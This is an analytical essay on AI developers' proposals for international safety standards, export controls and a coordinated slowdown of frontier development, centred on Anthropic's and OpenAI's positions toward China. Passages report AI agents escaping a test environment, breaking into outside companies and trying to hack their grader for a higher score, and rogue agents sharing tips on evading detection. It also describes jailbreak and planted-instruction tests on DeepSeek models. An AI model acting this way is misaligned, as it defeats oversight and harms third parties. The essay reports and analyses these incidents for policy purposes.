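# AI Companies' Proposals for International Safety Standards That Preserve a Competitive Lead

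## What the companies propose and the terms needed to follow it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have asked governments for common international safety rules. Several of them also ask the US government to keep China behind in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, make both requests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for testing methods that countries share and for tighter limits on chip sales, arguing that American leadership in computing power is itself "a frontier safety strategy".

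This is an odd pair of requests to make of a rival, because China would have to accept common rules on a technology while the other party worked to keep it from catching up. The companies think the lead makes safety feasible and a deal possible, but many of their critics think pursuing a lead makes a deal unlikely.

### What a lead consists of

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. That level rises as the technology improves, so a model can stop being a frontier model even if it hasn't changed.

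A lead is the time, in months, by which one developer or country is ahead of another in model capability. A company's lead can change without its country's lead changing. For example, Anthropic can lose its lead over OpenAI without the United States losing any of its lead over China. Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, estimates that the United States leads China by "at least several months" but concedes that such estimates are uncertain.

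Much of the dispute over China concerns compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Talent and ideas cross borders easily, but the best chips come from a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries, so those governments can restrict who gets them. They do this through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to other countries. One gap, Anthropic points out, is that US law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it, so a Chinese company can rent time on chips in Southeast Asia that it could not lawfully buy.

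Followers can also keep up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This gives them much of the stronger model's capability at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distill their own models. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attacks" for cases in which Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards.

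Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, has made these issues more urgent. OpenAI sees early signs of it in today's systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributes a drastic acceleration in AI development since about the summer of 2026 to it. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months may grow into a much larger one, and safety researchers have less time to understand each model before the next arrives. This strengthens the wish both to stay ahead and to slow down.

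### Standard, pace limit and treaty

Company statements tend to run together three requests that differ in what they demand and in who could grant them.

A safety standard is a stated requirement for testing, safeguards, security or reporting that several developers follow. For instance, developers might agree to check before release whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to guard its parameters against theft. A standard governs how a developer builds and releases a model, and slows the developer only to the extent that testing takes time.

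A pace limit restricts how fast capabilities advance. The companies now call this pacing, which Amodei distinguishes from a halt: training continues, but developers take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. A pace limit could slow a developer even if it passed every test in a standard.

Here, "treaty" loosely means a promise between states. It may contain a safety standard, a limit on the pace of AI development, both or neither. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is cooperation on AI safety, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

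A single company can adopt a standard immediately and at modest cost, but if it adopts a pace limit alone, it gives ground to its rivals. If it agrees on a limit with those rivals, it may break competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Some proposals therefore need an antitrust waiver, which is government permission for competitors to make agreements that the law might otherwise forbid. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Governments would also have to sign any treaty, because companies cannot.

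The three also affect the lead differently. If every developer runs the same tests, their order stays roughly the same, and if they all slow down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. If only the leaders slow down, the followers close the gap. A company can therefore ask for strict standards, a shared pace limit and a long national lead without contradicting itself on paper, but the combination becomes difficult when the country that is behind has to consent to it.

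Any of these promises is more credible with verification, meaning a way for one party to confirm that another is keeping an agreement. One method is to place embedded evaluators in each company. These are outside assessors with employee-like access, who can watch how a developer trains a model as well as test the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station inside banks. Another method is testing by a public body. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the federal government. The whole discussion is also subject to a suspicion of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they were meant to restrain. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation.

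### What the companies promised between 2023 and 2025

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, to inspect AI systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. The new body would cover only projects above a threshold of capability or compute, and smaller ones would face no licences or audits. The post also suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. The three men expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries to follow. They did not mention China, export controls or the need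 to stay ahead of anyone.

No government has built the agency, and no state has capped the yearly growth of capability. What followed was the voluntary first stage.

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to Washington: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would test models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four promises concerned labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can do, research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The administration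 had consulted twenty other countries about the list, not including China.

The eight White House commitments were loose standards, with no thresholds, no penalties and no body to check compliance. They lasted mainly as a template for later proposals. The agreement that companies signed in Seoul the next year repeated all eight, lightly reworded, and in 2026 OpenAI still counted the White House commitments among the building blocks of a future federal law.

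Days after the Washington meeting, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. The Forum's most concrete product is an agreement to share information. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the agreement covers flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had successfully shared such information, but it did not disclose which firms had shared what, so an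 outsider cannot tell whether the arrangement has much effect. The Forum has also publicly condemned distillation attacks, so a body that four American companies founded for safety now also helps defend the American lead.

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the nearest thing to an international standard. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company. The UK government added four more companies on 7 February 2025, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to twenty, three of them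 Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, never signed.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and say what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme, signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk below the threshold, so the standard includes a conditional stop. Governments hosted the ceremony, but the companies made the promises and each set its own thresholds.

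The signatories' record of publishing the safety frameworks they promised is mixed, and worse on the Chinese side. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. None of the three Chinese signatories is on the list, but neither are Mistral, Inflection or the Technology Innovation Institute, so the failure to publish is not limited to China. IBM and Samsung published documents that METR does not count as frameworks for severe risk. Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute looked in mid-2026. However, it answered the institute's survey, and its chief executive had signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, which no leader of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had done. The institute's reviewers also found that Z.ai's approach to severe risk largely consists of following Chinese government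 guidance, so a company that breaks its promise to publish a framework may still operate under rules.

The existing frameworks commit companies to little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. The criteria are strict for such a young industry, and they measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so immature science only partly explains the low scores. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development, and that several measure a model's risk relative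 to what competitors have already released. If every developer does that, safety standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

The companies have weakened their promises to pause more than their promises to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

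The Seoul commitments did give legislators something to build on, and part of them has become law, though so far only in the West. Developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that requires a safety framework, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. The California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the European code, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position.

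By the Paris summit, the demand for a lead had become more prominent. Anthropic's first point in its statement on the summit was that democracies must lead in AI and pay more attention to the supply of chips. Anthropic also welcomed the Seoul frameworks and asked governments to enforce their transparency.

### The positions in 2026

Three company positions now dominate the debate, two of them from Anthropic. Its May 2026 paper argues for securing a lead of 12 to 24 months and claims that safety talks go best from that position of strength. Amodei's September essay proposes a coordinated slowdown, first by each company, then by the democracies, then by the world. OpenAI's June blueprint emphasizes common standards, which CAISI and its counterparts abroad would develop while the United States protects its advantage in compute.

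Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute reviewed such statements in July and found that all of them depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Amodei's November essay describes first steps that Anthropic has since taken alone, but he still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

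The critics object for different reasons. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the company now winning the race should help set its speed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction: if AI may escape human control, it is unclear what a country gains by having more of it first. ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, likens the May paper's confidence about China to religious dogma in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. By contrast, Leavy (2026) objects to the slowdown itself in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

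## The case for securing a lead before negotiating

Anthropic published its paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* in May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China. Congress was debating chip exports at the time, as The Decoder noted in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

Anthropic argues that if Washington tightens export controls and stops distillation, Chinese developers will have far less compute and no cheap way to copy American models, and American models will pull 12 to 24 months ahead. That lead would let American companies and regulators take their time over safety without fearing that China will overtake them, and it would give Beijing more reason to cooperate. Anthropic has a good deal of evidence for the early steps of this argument but very little for the last one, that a lead would make Beijing more willing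 to cooperate.

### From chips to a lead

Anthropic grants that China has talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy. But China lacks compute, and Anthropic doubts that clever algorithms can make up for this, because finding them takes many experiments, which need chips. As AI models do more of the research, the side with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers, so its lead in compute should also give it a lead in ideas.

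The main evidence that export controls work is the weakness of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the dominant American designer, in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The numbers match those in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire took the performance of each chip from the two companies' published roadmaps and multiplied it by the number of chips each company was likely to make. The 4% and 2% figures assume that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which is very generous to Huawei. Anthropic could have made a stronger argument with McGuire's middle case, which assumes half as many chips and puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

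A newer estimate supports the 2026 figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the component that feeds data to the processor. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

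Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips, so Huawei's output is only part of China's compute. For the two countries as a whole, Anthropic cites a forecast ratio of roughly 11 to 1, which it attributes to "one study" without naming it in the text. The forecast holds only if Washington strengthens its restrictions. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) put the existing ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April. If the two figures count roughly the same thing, tighter controls would preserve the American advantage but not widen it much. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated an advantage of 21 to 49 times, but it counted only chips made in 2026 and assumed that none reached China through exports or smuggling.

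Anthropic doesn't show how many months of lead a ratio like this should produce, but a rough calculation is possible. According to McGuire, the compute that goes into a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with one eleventh of the compute would reach any given size of training run about 20 months later, which falls inside Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. But the United States already has an advantage of about ten to one, and its actual lead is much shorter than 20 months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported an even smaller gap in agentic work, where a model carries out a task of many steps by itself, with GLM-5.2 able to match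 models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese companies get around the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. The Decoder reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models by generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that such distillation is illegal and to make it easier for American companies to share intelligence about it. It also wants more money for enforcement against smuggling, and rules that cover foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. The measures would reinforce each other, because distillation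 itself takes some compute.

Another possible explanation for the short lead is that research ideas spread so quickly that compute matters less than the calculation above assumes. In that case, closing the loopholes would add fewer months than Anthropic hopes. The technical half of the argument is weakest here, because Anthropic does not estimate how many months China gains from each loophole, so the paper doesn't show which explanation is right.

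It is easier to show that looser controls would help China. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than any Huawei makes. Rules released in January 2026 let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. According to *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, sales at that limit would raise China's total processing power by over 250% above its projected level for 2026. That would cut the American advantage from ten to one to around three to one.

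Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that China still can't make enough good ones. Epoch's forecast supports Anthropic's view, at least for this decade, with Huawei's chips trailing Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030 or later.

### Two versions of 2028

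Anthropic describes a continuing contest between countries on four fronts, and dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. The most important front is intelligence, or which country builds the most capable models. Domestic adoption is how well a country uses those models in its economy and government, and global distribution is whose chips and models the rest of the world uses. Anthropic also names a fourth front, resilience, which means staying politically stable while AI upends the economy, but leaves it for later discussion. A country with slightly worse models could still lead overall if it adopted them faster and sold them more cheaply.

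Anthropic made a stronger claim in an earlier submission on export controls, where it predicted that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage".

In the favourable scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes by 2028. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. When an American company makes a large advance that year, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies sell almost only to a few autocracies. The lead attracts more allies and customers to the United States, which makes the lead more secure. It also gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and other disputes.

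In the unfavourable scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, but a government campaign has spread them through China's economy and army faster than American models have spread at home. Chinese military hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, using older chips and second-rate but cheap models.

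In its summary of the paper, Anthropic warns that China might overtake America, but in the scenario Chinese models still trail. The scenario looks much like 2026 in model capability, except that the models can do more damage. Anthropic believes an army could field a new capability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks, so a lead of a few months would not protect anyone for long. If armies take years to absorb new technology, as they usually have, a lead of a few months matters much less, whichever country holds it.

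### From a lead to safer development

Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies in both countries will release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A lead also gives defenders time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws.

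Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Its paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It cites no source for this count. The count is consistent with the Chinese companies' failure to publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul. However, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has published results from its own evaluations of frontier risks.

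The other figure comes from CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested agents built on these models by planting malicious instructions where the agents would encounter them. DeepSeek's agents were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions, and in a simulated environment they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

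The difference is large, but it concerns one company and a model from May 2025, and Chinese practice has changed since then. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that new curbs limited the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. These steps don't show that Chinese models are now as hard to misuse as American ones. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, and safeguards offer less protection in those models.

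The figures support the claim that it matters who builds a dangerous capability first. They don't show that a close race makes developers careless, because DeepSeek might have weak safeguards at any distance from the frontier. A wider gap might even make Chinese safety worse. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese developers as treating safety mainly as compliance, but several people there also said the chip shortage leaves less compute for testing. They have an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible.

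Even with a lead over China, American companies would still be racing one another. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a small number of American developers share the frontier, and any that stopped to test for an extra six months could lose customers to the others. The national lead would give them time, but they would need a law or an agreement among themselves to ensure they used it for safety.

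Anthropic could make a better argument for the lead than the one in its paper. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and agrees with China that both will pause for six months. If China secretly carries on, the United States is still a year ahead when the pause ends. With a lead of only three months, it would end up three months behind. A country with a long lead can therefore risk an agreement that it can't fully verify, and it has room to slow down even without an agreement. These advantages don't depend on China's goodwill, but they explain only why the United States might agree to a deal, not why China would.

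### A coalition of democracies

Amodei has held some version of this view since at least October 2024. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

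The two scenarios came a few months later. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, traces them to a January 2025 post in which Amodei said he expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027. Amodei argued there that China might win even if it started level with the democracies, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. This is why he has never thought it enough for the democracies to match China.

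The fullest version of the coalition is in Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and thinks a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other against hostile AI and make sure that together they had enough cyberdefences, drones and secure compute for classified work. They would also share the economic gains, for instance by aligning their rules for approving medicines so that drugs discovered with AI reach patients sooner.

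The safety rules would be compatible across the coalition, so that a company could comply in several countries without starting over in each. Amodei bases them on aircraft regulation. An outside body would have to test each model above a compute threshold for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the risk that humans lose control of it, and its capacity to automate AI research in ways that make those dangers worse. A government could block a model that failed. Companies would have to guard their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

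To join, a country would have to renounce the use of AI for repression and adopt safeguards against it. For the United States, Amodei recommends safeguards that include banning fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and ending the government's bulk purchases of personal data for surveillance. He says American law still permits those purchases, so the United States, the coalition's most important founder, does not yet meet his standard. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The group would start with like-minded democracies and admit others as they met its conditions, in the hope that the whole world would eventually join.

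This is a reasonable way to spread safety rules among countries that want American chips and don't much mind the conditions. A Gulf monarchy or a small state with no AI industry might well accept. China is a much harder case, because Anthropic objects to the Chinese government's use of AI for censorship and surveillance, which it expects to grow as the technology improves. To join the coalition, the Communist Party would have to give up tools it uses to stay in power, which is far more than agreeing to test models for biological risks. A safety agreement with China would almost certainly have to be separate and narrower, and Amodei's June essay does not propose one.

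### Why China would accept terms

The May paper discusses talks in a few sentences. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with "AI experts in China", but it cites no past negotiation to show that a large lead helps and doesn't say what it would ask of Beijing. Dialogue between experts is also a modest aim, since they can exchange test methods without either government promising anything. It isn't obvious that they need a 12-month gap between their countries to do that.

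Securing a lead first would produce a binding agreement only if China responded to weakness by making concessions. It might do so if it had lost hope of catching up and preferred rules that bind the leader over having no rules. It would also have its own reasons to fear an accident with an American system. But a freeze or a shared limit on the pace of development would make China's inferiority permanent. If Beijing believed Amodei's comparison with swordsmen and Marines, it would have strong reason to spend whatever it took to escape that position, and to suspect that any limit the Americans proposed was meant to keep it there. A more decisive lead would be worth more to the United States but harder for China to accept. Ding adds that tighter chip controls will themselves undermine cooperation on safety.

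To use its lead as leverage, the United States also needs something to offer or threaten. It could offer China chips in exchange for inspections, or access to its best models in exchange for a limit on training runs. Either offer would shorten the lead, and the May paper is an argument for never shortening it. Anthropic writes of using leverage to "incentivize cooperation" without naming anything that Washington would give up. Amodei's coalition would supply chips, but only to countries that accept its whole programme. Threatening to tighten controls further would require a smaller concession from Washington, but the threat loses force if controls are already as tight as Washington can make them, and it won't work unless Washington is also willing to relax them in return for good behaviour.

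Anthropic does not say how long the lead must be before talks begin, and in the favourable scenario it is still growing in 2028. By then American companies would already have the most powerful systems in the world. If such a system escaped human control, it would most likely be an American one, a year or two before China had anything comparable. Only American caution could prevent that, because an agreement with Beijing in 2029 would come too late.

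Amodei allows that the rest of the world may never join the coalition. Even then, he writes, it would leave democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. His strategy can therefore succeed on its own terms without an agreement with China, and the Chinese government can see that.

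## The case for slowing down together in steps

Four months after the May paper, Amodei published a different strategy. He now wanted American companies to slow down immediately, whether or not they had secured a long lead. Many employees of those companies, including Amodei, had already asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. The count reached 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison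 (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. Senior signatories included Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Ilya Sutskever, who now has his own company, Safe Superintelligence, also signed. He had co-written OpenAI's 2023 post that suggested capping the yearly growth of frontier capability.

The signatories argue that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody can yet slow the whole frontier on purpose. The signatories want the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

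The signatories ask for a way to slow or stop AI development, but they do not ask anyone to use it yet. Mowshowitz stresses this point in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post in his AI newsletter. It probably explains how so many people at competing companies could sign, since even someone who wants AI to advance at full speed may want a way to stop it in an emergency. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, infers from the request that if slowing down alone would put any company or country at too great a disadvantage, they must slow down together, and each needs a way to check that the others are keeping their commitments.

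The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed, on 21 July, that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and reached the open internet. The agents had broken into at least two outside companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

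Anthropic had been moving in this direction before the breach. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the company as urging its rivals towards a form of arms control for AI.

### Why slow down now

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the recent acceleration that he attributes to recursive self-improvement. He writes that if this acceleration continues unchecked, it could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results.

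The other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

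Amodei also rejects the idea that this was one company's mistake, because Anthropic and others have had similar, milder incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) supports him, at least as far as OpenAI is concerned. It reports an earlier episode, which OpenAI had kept quiet about, in which rogue agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection. These incidents are good evidence that current agents can work together in ways their developers did not intend, but much weaker evidence for the 6-to-12-month forecast, which Amodei offers only as a personal worry.

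The two reasons are much stronger together. There would be less need to slow down if models were improving quickly but reliably did what their developers wanted. If they misbehaved but improved slowly, developers could fix each problem before the next model arrived. Amodei fears that models' capabilities will grow faster than developers learn to correct their misbehaviour.

This was a large change of position. In January 2026 Amodei had called AI an existential risk but thought slowing down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026) traces the shift in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, a commentary for the French journal Le Grand Continent.

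Amodei still thinks the people who called for a pause in 2023 were wrong then, because nobody could say how they would use the extra time. Models at that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Researchers could learn little from them about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Amodei compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes even an extra year or two of such work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

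This is a good argument about laboratory research, but extra time had other uses. Governments could have spent 2023 working out how to verify a limit on training, or how competitors might lawfully agree on one. Neither task required a more capable model. Three years later, the July signatories were still asking for those tools, and Amodei's own plan depends on them.

His estimate of a year or two is also open to dispute. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. Nobody can settle this by measurement yet, but it matters a great deal to the rest of the plan because the United States might be able to slow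 down for one year by itself, whereas a ten-year slowdown would almost certainly require China's agreement.

### The three steps

Amodei proposes that companies start by embedding evaluators who would have the same access as the company's own risk staff and could publish without its approval. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The steps need not happen strictly in this order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

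Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators immediately and asked governments to require them at other companies. It has since begun working with some evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has recommended similar steps across the industry. Puel calls Anthropic's measures modest, but is too generous in describing them as the first that a laboratory had promised unilaterally. Anthropic and its rivals had all made unilateral pledges to pause at danger thresholds, and by July had weakened or dropped them. The new promise is easier to keep because a company that lets evaluators in gives up some privacy but can continue training at full speed.

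Evaluators are still important to the plan, because no company will slow down for long on a competitor's word alone. Amodei also expects Anthropic's example to spread through what he calls a "race to the top", which his November essay illustrates with recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This could plausibly spread a practice that costs little, but it is harder to see how it would spread a slowdown, because a company that copied one could lose customers as well as gain recruits.

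That requires the companies to coordinate, in some cases with an antitrust waiver. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, both responded favourably within days. This was encouraging, but neither agreed to a particular limit, because Amodei had not proposed one.

Two months later, Leicht (2026), who writes about AI policy, argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that the discussion's main weakness was that nobody had defined how to pace AI development. This let opponents attack proposals that no one had made and supporters promise benefits that would never arrive. Leicht still thinks pacing is more sensible than a pause, after which a country may have to resume from a worse position. Pacing would let policymakers go faster when security and institutions can cope and slower when they can't.

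Amodei was most tentative about the final step, coordination with authoritarian governments. He wrote that democracies should "attempt" it "to the extent this is possible" and take seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

### A ladder of global agreements

Amodei would start with agreements that are in everyone's interest. His example, which Nolan reports, is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Increasingly ambitious agreements would require shared testing before release, then limit how fast AI can improve itself and, at the extreme, impose a complete freeze. Each step is harder than the last, largely because a country has more to gain by cheating.

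A ban on AI-made biological weapons is the easiest step because neither side needs such weapons to compete. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already prohibits them, and a pathogen that escaped could kill people in both countries. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that no one was breaking the ban, but a government that broke it would not gain a better AI industry. Each country could also enforce much of the ban at home by requiring developers to make their models refuse to help build these weapons.

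Shared testing before release requires more, because the two governments would have to agree on which dangers to test for, what result counts as a failure, and whether a model that fails must stay unreleased. They would also have to reveal some of what they know. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid, for instance, shows the other side which attacks the testers consider feasible. A country that skipped the tests would gain some weeks in the market, a real advantage but probably not a lasting one. The larger problem is that tests before release don't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, including those it uses to build the next generation.

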